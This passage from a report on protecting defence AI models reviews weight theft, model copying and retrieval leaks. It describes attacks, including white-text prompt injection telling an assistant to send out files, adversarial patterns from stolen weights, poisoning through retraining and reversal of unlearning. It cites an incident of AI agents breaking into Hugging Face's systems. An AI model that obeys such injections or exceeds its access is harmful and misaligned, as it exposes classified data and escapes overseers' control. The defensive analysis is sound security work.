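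A drone or vehicle often has to carry its model on board, because an enemy can jam its radio link. It then can't follow one of the 19 controls for weights in RAND's guide, which is to store them on secure servers and not on local devices. The enemy may also capture the hardware in good condition. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that it had captured nearly intact, and it later built drones of the same shape.

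For such equipment, the Tailoring Guide's main instruction is to put the model's evidence in the weapon's or device's security file. It also recommends that intelligence analysts assess whether the system gives soldiers a technical advantage. If it does, the department's separate anti-tamper policy applies. The guide recommends tamper resistance as a control when designing a system, but doesn't list it for systems in use. The safest course is to load only what the agency could accept losing, such as a small vehicle recogniser trained on unclassified photographs, with no adapters from any compartment.

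### What a thief gains

A thief can try to recover training data from a stolen model, and can also use the model without having requests logged or refused. For a recognition model, the greater danger may be that the thief can learn to fool it. With the weights, an enemy can calculate how changing each part of an image would alter the model's output, and design a paint pattern that makes the model classify a tank as a lorry. A pattern designed using the weights from one captured drone should then work against every drone that carries the same model, until engineers retrain the model and update every aircraft.

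A thief who takes only the weights does not get the document store, which is another strong argument for permission-checked retrieval.

File size offers some protection. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If A's data centre limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, which is plenty for text answers, an intruder would need 140 days to send the model out. But an adapter for compartment X, at the proportions in the LoRA example, would be about 1.1 gigabytes, and the intruder could send it out in little more than a day. The intruder would still need the base model, which is easy to get if its developer has published it. A dishonest administrator with a portable drive could take both at once, whatever the network limit.

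*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attack it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | A few days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
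| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND wrote the levels for commercial AI companies and judged that level 5 was not yet achievable. A model trained on intercepts would interest the attackers in the bottom row. The levels measure only how hard the weights are to steal, so a level 5 system could still reveal to B's analyst what was in compartment X.

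### Encryption, confidential computing and tamper resistance

Encrypting the weights file makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless without the key. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into its memory to answer a question, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them from there. RAND's 19 controls include encryption in storage and in transit, but none specifically protects weights in memory while the model is answering questions.

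*Confidential computing* is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside the chip, so even the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, of what software it is running. An agency can withhold the key to its weights until it has checked that statement. The agency still has to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the approved software could leak the weights from inside the protected area.

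Confidential computing gives weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could forge attestations. The manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside the scope of the technology's protections. Confidential computing is therefore most useful in a guarded cloud data centre, where the main worry is remote intruders and the provider's own administrators, and offers much less protection on a captured vehicle.

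Tamper-resistant hardware is designed to protect the keys if a system is captured. It stores them in a chip surrounded by sensors, and the chip erases them if it detects drilling, unusual voltage or an opened case. The erasure needs power, so an attacker may try to cut the supply or freeze the chip first. If the sensors are too sensitive, a hard landing could trigger the erasure and leave a drone without a usable model mid-mission. Engineers can instead load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails, but then a drone that restarts in flight cannot use its model. The American anti-tamper directive is public, but most of the technical detail is not, so outsiders cannot judge how well fielded systems would resist an attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

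Even if tamper resistance is perfect, an enemy with a working drone can still use its model by holding pictures in front of the camera and watching what the drone does.

### Copying a model through its answers

The same approach works against a language model on a guarded server. An attacker asks it many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy does not have the original's weights, but it can behave much like the original on the subjects the questions covered. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make a small model, Alpaca, follow instructions by training it on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model.

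Attackers can recover part of a model's weights through some interfaces. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using token probabilities from the company's interface. OpenAI then changed the interface. An operator can avoid this particular attack by giving users only text.

Query limits and alarms for unusual patterns will catch an outsider who tries to copy a model quickly, but they are much less useful against a customer. Suppose that 500 analysts at B each ask A's assistant 20 questions a day for 250 working days. B's files would then hold 2.5 million questions and answers, nearly 50 times as many as were used to train Alpaca. If B's engineers later trained their own assistant on those files, they would copy part of A's model without breaking into anything or intending harm. Any X material in the answers would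 then be in the weights of a model on B's Secret network, and A would have no control over who used that model.

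## Deployment: tracking classification through prompts, documents and tools

Guarding the weights does not control where a working assistant puts the information it reads. Once agency A deploys its assistant, new documents enter the model's context every day, including some that adversaries wrote. The assistant may keep notes from one session to the next. If A also lets it work as an agent, it can query databases and send messages, and each action can carry information out of a compartment.

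An agent works in a loop. The model processes the conversation so far and outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop can repeat many times for one task, so a document the agent reads at the start can influence a message it sends at the end. Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

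An assistant's memory can leak information without an attack. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) give the example of an assistant that serves a research group. It saves one scientist's methods to a shared file and later uses the file to answer a colleague's question about the group's work, revealing unpublished research. At A, the first user might hold an approval for compartment X that the second lacks. Ordinary tests would probably miss the leak because current benchmarks clear the memory between tasks, as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes.

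### Instructions hidden in documents

*Prompt injection* is text in a document that the model treats as an instruction. A foreign newspaper story might contain an instruction, perhaps in white type on a white page, for any AI system to attach its most recent files to its next message. The model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the newspaper story as one stream of tokens, and may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had written it. Unlike a backdoor, prompt injection doesn't require tampering with the weights. The attacker only has to write something that the assistant will read, and A's assistant routinely reads text written by adversaries.

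Developers train models to ignore such text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that training can never guarantee that a model will ignore it. A marker that identifies text as coming from the system is itself text, so an attacker can copy it, and a filter that judges text by its content has the same weakness. They compare this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them. The lasting fix was to send commands and data to the database separately. They support their argument with a proof sketch, but it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model would fail. An adversary who knows that A is listening could try many wordings, though it might never learn which ones worked.

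### Labels on everything the agent reads

Information-flow control limits what an agent can do after reading malicious text, rather than trying to recognise that text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each item of data two labels. The confidentiality label can be a simple level or a list of permitted readers. The integrity label says whether the item is trusted or untrusted, which depends on who could have written it. Keeping the labels separate avoids the problem with SAFEFLOW's single number.

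When the agent combines items, FIDES applies Denning's rule to their confidentiality labels, and one untrusted item makes the whole result untrusted. FIDES accepts any labels that form a lattice, so it could use classification levels and compartments. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, expresses government classification this way. Because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context influenced a model's output, FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

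Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- A message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it.

The second rule alone would not stop an injected instruction from steering the agent, but it would keep the agent from sending secrets to the wrong people. The program that applies the rules is not a language model, so no wording in a document can change how it applies them.

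One untrusted email would soon make the whole conversation untrusted and block most useful actions. FIDES therefore puts such items in *variables*. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the contents and puts the summary in a new variable, which inherits the original variable's label.

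Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that combines 97 tasks in four simulated settings with a set of prompt injections. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
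|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without variables. With the checks on, variables raised the average completion rate from 42% to 50%, still below the unprotected agent's 84%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 percentage points.

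The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in trusted data. A defence organisation would have to label its documents without knowing where the attacks were. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against malicious third-party tools, and three kinds of attack still succeeded 11% to 23% of the time. The FIDES tests also used variables only for untrusted data and never for secret data, so the completion rates provide little evidence of how much keeping compartments apart would reduce task completion.

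### Noninterference

The strictest standard for secrecy is *noninterference*, which means that changing the high inputs must not change what a low observer sees. Suppose the intercepted officer says in one case that the missile battery will leave on Tuesday, and in another that it will leave on Thursday, with everything else identical. If A's system satisfies noninterference, an analyst at B sees exactly the same thing in both cases, however she words her questions.

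Formally, let *s* and *t* be two complete sets of inputs to a program P. Write s ≈ₙ t if they agree on every item that an observer with label *n* may read. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every *n*, *s* and *t*,

**s ≈ₙ t ⟹ P(s) ≈ₙ P(t)**

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than full noninterference. It blocks direct flows of secret data, but someone watching which tools the agent uses may still learn a little from its choices. If the agent consults a railway timetable only when an intercept mentions a train, the people who run the timetable service could notice. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because full noninterference would in effect ban any action visible to observers with lower clearance once a tool might have read something secret.

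*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of noninterference for a small programming language designed for agents. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that the model writes and runs itself. The proof is machine-checked in Lean, and the theorems apply directly to the software that runs the agents.

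A language model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. It also allows for runs that never finish, for example because a policy check stopped them. For each output *o* that the observer can see, take the larger of its probabilities under *s* and *t*. The theorem says that these add up to no more than 1:

**Σₒ max(Pr[P(s) gives o], Pr[P(t) gives o]) ≤ 1**

If every run finishes, this is possible only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If some runs do not finish, the gap between the two sets, measured as half the sum of the differences, is at most the average chance of not finishing. For example, if the checks stop 10% of runs when the intercept says Tuesday and 30% when it says Thursday, B could see a gap of at most 20 percentage points.

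Repetition can turn this small leak into a larger one. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence. CaMeL retries failed attempts in a loop outside its label tracking, so an attacker can learn one bit from whether each attempt fails and recover a whole secret over many attempts. They also found a leak through code that does not run. In the running example, a program could set an unclassified flag to "Tuesday" and change it only if the intercept contains another day. If the day is Tuesday, the program never changes the flag, so the flag never gets a secret label and its value reveals the day. Their own language stops the run when code that depends on a secret would alter a less secret conversation.

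The guarantee doesn't depend on the model behaving well. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly proves its system sound for a model that might write any program, although the proof leaves out randomness. But Garby and colleagues assume that someone has labelled every source correctly, and that all tools and data sources are inside the program, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

A more important assumption for A is that the two runs the theorem compares use the same model. The theorem therefore protects secrets in the model's inputs but not in its weights. If A uses the model it fine-tuned on compartment X, the proof does not cover what that model learned in training. An unmodified commercial model with permission-checked retrieval would avoid this gap.

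### One intercept in five steps

Suppose an analyst at A who holds every approval asks the assistant whether the battery has moved, and tells it to send an update to B and C. Permission checks on retrieval don't help here, because she is allowed to read everything the search finds. The assistant uses an unmodified commercial model. A's policy lets the assistant send text to anyone who is allowed to read everything in its context. It can request a new satellite pass only if that context is trusted.

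| Step | What enters the context | Label of the item | Label of the context afterwards | Send to B? | Send to C? | Request a satellite pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst's request | Secret, releasable to C; trusted | Secret, releasable to C; trusted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Satellite report of an empty site | Secret, releasable to C; trusted | Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Newspaper story about road closures | Unclassified; untrusted | Secret, releasable to C; untrusted | Yes | Yes | No |
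| 4 | Intercepted telephone call | Top Secret/X, no foreign release; untrusted | Top Secret/X, no foreign release; untrusted | No | No | No |
| 5 | The assistant's draft: "The site was empty on Wednesday" | Top Secret/X, no foreign release; untrusted | Unchanged | No | No | No |

Every fact in the draft comes from the satellite report, which B and C may both read. They could have received the same sentence after step 2, but after step 4 the checking program has to block it because the intercept was in the model's context when it wrote the draft. If the assistant saves the draft and reads it again next week while answering a question about fishing permits, that answer also becomes Top Secret/X.

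Computer scientists call this over-labelling *label creep*. It also spreads between agents that work together. Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents sharing out tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of them sensitive, and counted the high-label calls, meaning those that introduced a high label or ran under one. Layouts that passed messages through intermediaries had more of these calls, because each intermediary picked up the labels of whatever it relayed. With four sensitive calls in 20, a central coordinator raised the share of high-label calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout.

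Using more agents reduced the spread but added connections to monitor. If all the agents can talk to one another, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Assigning the sensitive calls to particular agents also helped, which suggests that A should have only one of its agents handle X. Even the ideal layout could not prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels. The simulation used only two labels and no language model, so its results are useful for comparing layouts but not for predicting how much work a real assistant would lose.

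### Keeping labels from spreading

One remedy is to isolate the reading step. In the example, the assistant could leave the intercept in a variable and have a separate model summarise it for A's analyst. The main conversation would stay at Secret, and the sentence about the empty site could go to B and C. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does this with temporary copies of the agent. A copy reads the risky document, returns an answer in a fixed format and disappears, leaving the main agent's label unchanged. In tests on two sets of tasks, the system completed between 64% and 91% of the work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. But the returned answer keeps its own label, so isolation alone would not let B read anything based on the intercept.

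The system can also restrict what the reading step may return. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could treat such small answers as trusted, or even as releasable. Releasing them is dangerous because one bit may be the whole secret. A yes or no to "Did the battery leave on Tuesday?" could expose the intercept. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so a system that released short answers would have to count them across all its users, and even then a single answer could reveal too much.

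A person can approve an exception. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes *endorsement*, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from *declassification*, which releases restricted data under a policy. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues extend FIDES so that the agent can ask its user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. They also give the agent the security policies so that it can take them into account when planning. Together, these changes cut the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

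They left out an equivalent for secrets because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer a person to approve each release. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action and leave the conversation's label unchanged. At A, an officer could approve releasing the sentence about the empty site to B, but the assistant's next sentence would need a new approval. This is safer than lowering the label of the whole conversation, but it returns A to the slow manual review it hoped to avoid. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them closely.

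A second language model could do the reviewing. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) includes such a checker, which answers only "safe" or "blocked" so that it cannot leak anything through explanations. A model would be faster than an officer, but if the text it checks comes from an attacker, Bhattarai and Vu's argument applies to it too. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, A would again be making a model a trusted subject.

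### Memory and usefulness

Persistent memory makes over-labelling worse because the labels build up over weeks. A single label for a whole session would soon make most of the memory unusable, so *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each stored item separately. Choosing which item to reuse is still a problem, because a model that reads its old notes to find the relevant one takes on their labels and is exposed to any instructions hidden in them.

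*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction, the agent could pay the attacker by faithfully following the user's request.

SPA stores each result in three parts: its contents, its label and a description. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. An ordinary program then works through the plan, combining labels at each step. A step that depends on a condition, such as whether an intercept mentions a train, also takes on the condition's label. This catches the indirect flows that FIDES allows. If any tool call would break the policy, the program rejects the whole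 plan. Otherwise the system follows the plan exactly, and each stored result comes back with its original label.

The memory worked fairly well. Girrens and Wang rewrote the AgentDojo tasks as conversations of two to five requests. With flow control on, the agent retrieved an earlier result in 90% of the cases where one was available, or 73% if we include cases where an earlier step had failed to store anything. Hiding the contents from the planner lowered task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5% with flow control off.

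Flow control itself reduced performance far more. The next table compares SPA with other systems that researchers have run with policy checks off and on. TypeGuard is the software built for *Language-Based Agent Control*, and Randori is an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their own programming language. The figures for CaMeL and Randori come from runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. SPA used a much smaller model, so the table is better for comparing each system's results with checks off and on than for ranking the systems.

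| System | AgentDojo tasks | Completed with checks off | Completed with checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | All, as single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | All, as several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard | Slack messaging | 71% | 38% |
| Randori | Banking | – | 75.0% |

Bhattarai and Vu propose that a usable system should lose less than 10% of its task success, but the three systems tested with and without flow control lost over 40%. Flow control also had little security to add in SPA's tests, because planning before reading anything had already defeated nearly all the attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of multi-request runs without flow control and 0.2% with it, and at least two of the successes recorded with it were plans that the checker had rejected. Girrens and Wang accept that the benchmark is a weak test of delayed attacks like the poisoned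 invoice.

Randori avoids most of the loss by rehearsing each plan in a simulated world and letting the planner endorse some untrusted data before it has seen any. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot be used to leak secrets, but it does let in false information. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment was described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

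Such cases are common in intelligence work. Most of SPA's rejected plans used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data, and A's assistant is meant to draw conclusions from what adversaries say and write. A could apply the strict rule only to actions such as requesting a satellite pass, and let the assistant use untrusted sources in written assessments that an analyst will check. A would still have to enforce secrecy everywhere. AgentDojo tests tasks such as emails and bank transfers, so it cannot show how much work an assistant could finish across real compartments.

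## After deployment: logs, testing, retraining and disposal

Once analysts start using agency A's assistant, A collects their questions, the documents the assistant retrieved, its replies, the analysts' ratings and corrections, error reports, and the scores from each round of testing. Corrections can be the most sensitive of these records. If the assistant reports that the missile battery left on Monday and an analyst changes this to Tuesday night, the log contains the correct time and shows that A has a source that could provide it.

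### What questions and test scores reveal

A log of questions shows what an agency wants to find out. Suppose that over two weeks planners at agency B ask about the tides at one beach, the weight limits of the bridges behind it, and whether the battery has moved. Each question is fairly harmless on its own, but together they suggest that B is planning a landing.

In *An Emerging Risk*, Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, calls the pattern that builds up in an officer's prompts a "cognitive fingerprint". Johnson imagines a student asking for an essay on how China would respond to an exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef. The student's follow-up questions would show how they reason about the problem. Johnson argues that moving officers from public chatbots to a protected government service secures the data but also gathers it in one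 place. The article offers no measurements, and nobody has shown publicly that an adversary could reconstruct American strategy from such prompts. In the beach example, an adversary wouldn't need to reconstruct anything, because the questions themselves reveal the plan.

Test scores show where a model is weak. The US Army dealt with this early on when it built TRACLM, a language model. In 2022, its Research and Analysis Center had used a small open model on classified networks to summarise documents from a large experiment, but it handled Army jargon poorly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the centre then fine-tuned three generations of models on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications.

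They also built MilBench, a set of tests that included four collections of 10,000 language exercises and 577 multiple-choice questions from officer courses. The third TRACLM averaged 69% across these and two general tests, up from 36% for the first. It scored 86% at judging whether one sentence followed another, but only 66% at recognising a paraphrase. MilBench's server logs every test question by question, which helps developers find faults in the training data. An adversary with the same kind of log for an intelligence assistant could see which subjects the assistant gets wrong.

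Ruiz and Sell wanted the MilBench test questions kept "close-hold", mainly because a model's score is meaningless if it has trained on the questions. They also wanted to keep the rankings internal, so that adversaries would not learn which models scored highest on Army knowledge. They noted that this secrecy might rule out testing commercial models unless the supplier could guarantee that it would keep no logs of the test. Some of the officer-course questions were already online, because they came from online study guides.

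### Has anyone measured the classification risk?

Ruiz and Sell considered TRACLM very unlikely to produce classified material because it had trained only on public text. They were less sure about "classification by compilation", the official term for combining information in a way that makes the result classified. They invited other researchers to use TRACLM to help measure the classification risks of language models.

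No public study appears to have done this in the two years since. The closest successor to TRACLM comes from South Korea. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on public American doctrine and a decade of official defence news. The researchers wrote their own tests, partly because outsiders often cannot get existing ones. Half of their question types concern the news, including what a deployment signals or what a new capability implies. Answering these is close to compilation, but the researchers graded the answers for qualities such as correctness and completeness, not for whether they would be classified. Their model got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right, while OpenAI's GPT-5 got 92% without the special training. If compiling public facts is dangerous, large general models may pose more of a risk than small military ones.

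Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, provides a method that could be adapted. The study tested what a reader could work out about invented companies from their public records. A reader's overall score, Acc, is the share of questions it answers correctly:

**Acc = L × RA + G**

Here L is the share of questions that can be answered from the public record, RA is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. Suppose 5% of the questions can be answered from the record, and the reader is a model that gets 80% of those right and guesses correctly on another 20% of all the questions. It scores 24%, but only 4 percentage points come from leaks.

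In Al Ameen's tests on 16 companies, six readers, four of them language models, all failed to correctly answer the same 56 of the 128 questions. Always giving the most common answer would have earned most of each reader's score. A test of TRACLM that only counted correct guesses about secrets could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

Applying the method to defence would require an answer key written by people who know the secrets. The key would be highly classified, which may be why no such measurement is public, though a classified one may exist.

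### Monitoring and re-categorisation

DoD's Tailoring Guide requires monitoring unless an authorising official accepts the risk of running a system without it and records the reasons in the system's repair plan and in a formal exception to policy. Monitors should look for behaviour that departs from what the model learned in training, floods of junk data meant to influence its outputs, and queries designed to make monitoring itself expensive. If B's 500 analysts each ask 20 questions a day and an alarm flags 1% of the questions, A's reviewers have 100 alerts to check every day. An insider who deliberately triggers another 500 alerts can hide a real theft among them.

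Security teams must review the system's controls at least once a year and scan for flaws whenever they add a model. Under the guide, the Pentagon's AI office and the system's owner decide how often to measure performance and what score is too low.

Under the guide, reviewers check a system's outputs for new types of data at re-authorisation, and what they find can change the system's category. The category rates the harm from a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. It is separate from the classification level, so an official could raise a system's category without anyone deciding that its outputs should be Top Secret. The guide does not specify how many outputs to read or what finding should trigger a change, and the authorising official makes the final decision. Reading outputs one at a time would also miss aggregation, which appears only when someone reads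 many of them together. A reviewer therefore needs a long run of logged outputs, which security staff would rather not keep.

### Keeping fewer logs, or fewer readers

Investigators need detailed logs to find a leak and work out who saw the material. But if all the logs are kept in a single store, that store needs the combined label of everything in them under Denning's rule, and it becomes one of the most valuable targets for an attacker in A's systems. A could limit this danger in several ways.

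| Method | What it protects against | What A loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold all logs at the highest label | Reading by B's analysts and most of A's staff | Few people hold enough approvals to investigate |
| Let only a few named reviewers read them | Casual browsing and most insiders | Speed; the reviewers also become targets |
| Delete logs after a short time | Theft of old material | The ability to trace leaks discovered late |
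| Keep summaries instead of full text | Theft of exact wording | The sentence that leaked may be missing |

The first two methods control who reads the logs but remove nothing from them. Summaries are less safe than they look because a summary of a Top Secret/X conversation is normally still Top Secret/X.

A could also store each conversation under its own label, so that people approved for X review only X. But reviewers may miss someone who takes a little from each of ten compartments, because each compartment's records may look normal. A central index would help by recording who asked, when, and which documents the assistant retrieved, but none of the text. If an intercept turned out to have the wrong label, A could list everyone whose context had included it. The index could not show that a reply had revealed something from the model's weights, and it would itself be sensitive, since it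 would show who was working on what. Even so, keeping the index for years and the full text for less time is probably the best compromise.

Records law limits how quickly an American agency can delete prompts and outputs. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires system owners to capture prompts, outputs and feedback and keep them as official records. It also tells staff to minimise the data they collect, but doesn't explain how to do both. The memo adds that the public may use the Freedom of Information Act to request prompts that qualify as records. Classified prompts are exempt, but someone could request thousands of unclassified ones and compile them.

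The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) lets agencies dispose of AI materials that count as federal records only under an approved schedule. FedScoop reports, however, that using AI does not in itself create a record and that use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. Security rules set their own minimums, such as the requirement in Australia's Information Security Manual that organisations keep searchable event logs for at least 12 months.

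### How retraining brings secrets back

Logs are attractive training data because they contain real questions from analysts, often with corrections. Ruiz and Sell planned to use recorded conversations with earlier versions of TRACLM for *direct preference optimisation*. This method adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two answers to the same question more likely relative to the worse one.

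At A, the danger could develop as follows. An analyst approved for X asks about the battery, and the assistant retrieves the intercept and answers "Tuesday night". She rates the answer highly. Months later, an engineer exports all the highly rated answers, without their labels, to improve the model that serves everyone. An analyst at B asks a similar question, and the new model answers "Tuesday night" from its weights. The retrieval system checked permissions correctly every time, but the new model had been trained on classified data.

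The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* calls this route from one user's prompt to another user's answer theoretically possible. It adds that developers often reduce the risk by doing much of the training before users have access. Retraining on logs removes that protection.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found that models reproduced some training documents word for word even though the usual average leakage scores did not show it. A 16-token prompt was enough, and training on text without duplicates made no detectable difference. A should therefore test individual log entries, starting with the most sensitive.

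Retraining also gives users a way to poison the model. An analyst at B who asks 20 questions a day could plant 250 bad examples in 13 working days. That number worked in the backdoor experiment, but the comparison is rough because the experiment used complete documents. The Tailoring Guide lists continued training after deployment among its threats, and advises owners to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into use.

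The safest rule is to keep each log entry's label and use the entry only to train models or adapters at that label. Developers can also train without logs. Park and colleagues made about 19,000 preference pairs without any users by pairing answers based on their source documents with flawed alternatives written by another model.

### What machine unlearning can remove

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A defence organisation might want this after data that should have been kept out enters the training set, or when an ally withdraws permission to use a report.

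Exact unlearning, which means retraining without the data, is reliable but expensive unless A has confined the data to a single adapter and can retrain only that adapter. It removes only what came from the deleted documents, so a fact that also appears in other reports will remain. An attacker who has the model from both before and after exact unlearning can compare the two versions to find what A deleted. In 2025, Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues did this using token probabilities, and in some cases doubled the success rate of extracting the deleted text.

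Approximate unlearning is cheaper because it adjusts the existing weights. A simple version looks for weights *w* that minimise

**L_keep(w) − λ × L_forget(w)**

Each L measures how badly the model predicts one of two sets of text, the set to keep or the set to forget, and λ sets the balance between them. The model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text but stays good at predicting the rest. This can stop it from repeating a passage in ordinary use, but the information often remains in the weights.

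Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2025 by compressing models after unlearning. Methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left it with 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored each weight in four bits, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of it, much as 0.312 and 0.305 both round to 0.3. Engineers often compress models to fit them on vehicles and drones, so an armed force could remove a secret from a model in its data centre and accidentally restore it when preparing the model for the field.

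Someone with a copy of the weights can also deliberately reverse unlearning. Zora Che and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods.

More thorough methods take more computation. Bruce W. Lee and colleagues (2025) partly scrambled an unlearned model's weights, then trained it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation. Removing the data before training also works well. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a model's original training data, and the model then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the subject.

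These experiments mostly removed whole subjects or skills, and none used intelligence reports. Unlearning may help reduce accidental leaks while A retrains a model. Like extraction tests, it provides little evidence to justify lowering the label on the weights.

### Disposal

When A retires the assistant, the Tailoring Guide requires it to deal with the model's data, weights, test results, containers and web applications as well as the machines. A *container* packages a program with everything it needs to run, so an old one may include a complete working copy of the model. The guide doesn't list prompt logs or user ratings, but its general warning about the large amount of data in these systems clearly applies to them. Records that A must keep by law will outlast the system and need their own protection.

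For physical storage, the guide refers to the National Security Agency's manual on destroying devices. A cannot shred the disks that hold its cloud data, so for that data the guide relies on destroying the encryption keys. This works only if A encrypted everything from the start and nobody kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. RAND sensibly includes decommissioning in the design stage as well as in operation.

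Other advice in the guide makes disposal harder. It recommends keeping backups and earlier configurations so that engineers can restore a working version if an update fails or someone tampers with the model. After a spill, each of those copies may contain the data A is trying to destroy, and restoring one would bring back what A had just unlearned. A therefore needs a list of every saved version and the data used to train it. It should also guard or destroy old test results as carefully as the weights, because a replacement trained on the same reports may have many of the same weaknesses.

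## What outputs reveal about the data behind them

Agency A can restrict access to its assistant's weights, logs and test scores, but it built the assistant to write for people outside the agency. Readers at agency B or ally C can compare a reply with last month's replies, or have another language model study it. A checker that searches replies for the intercept's wording would miss much of what those readers could find.

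### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose the satellite report, the newspaper story and the intercepted call are all in the assistant's context again. The most obvious leak would be to state the secret outright. For example, "The battery left on Tuesday night" includes a time that only the intercept supplied. The assistant can also hint at the secret through wording or emphasis. It might write "has almost certainly left" where the satellite report supports only "has probably left", or dwell on Tuesday's road closures for no obvious reason.

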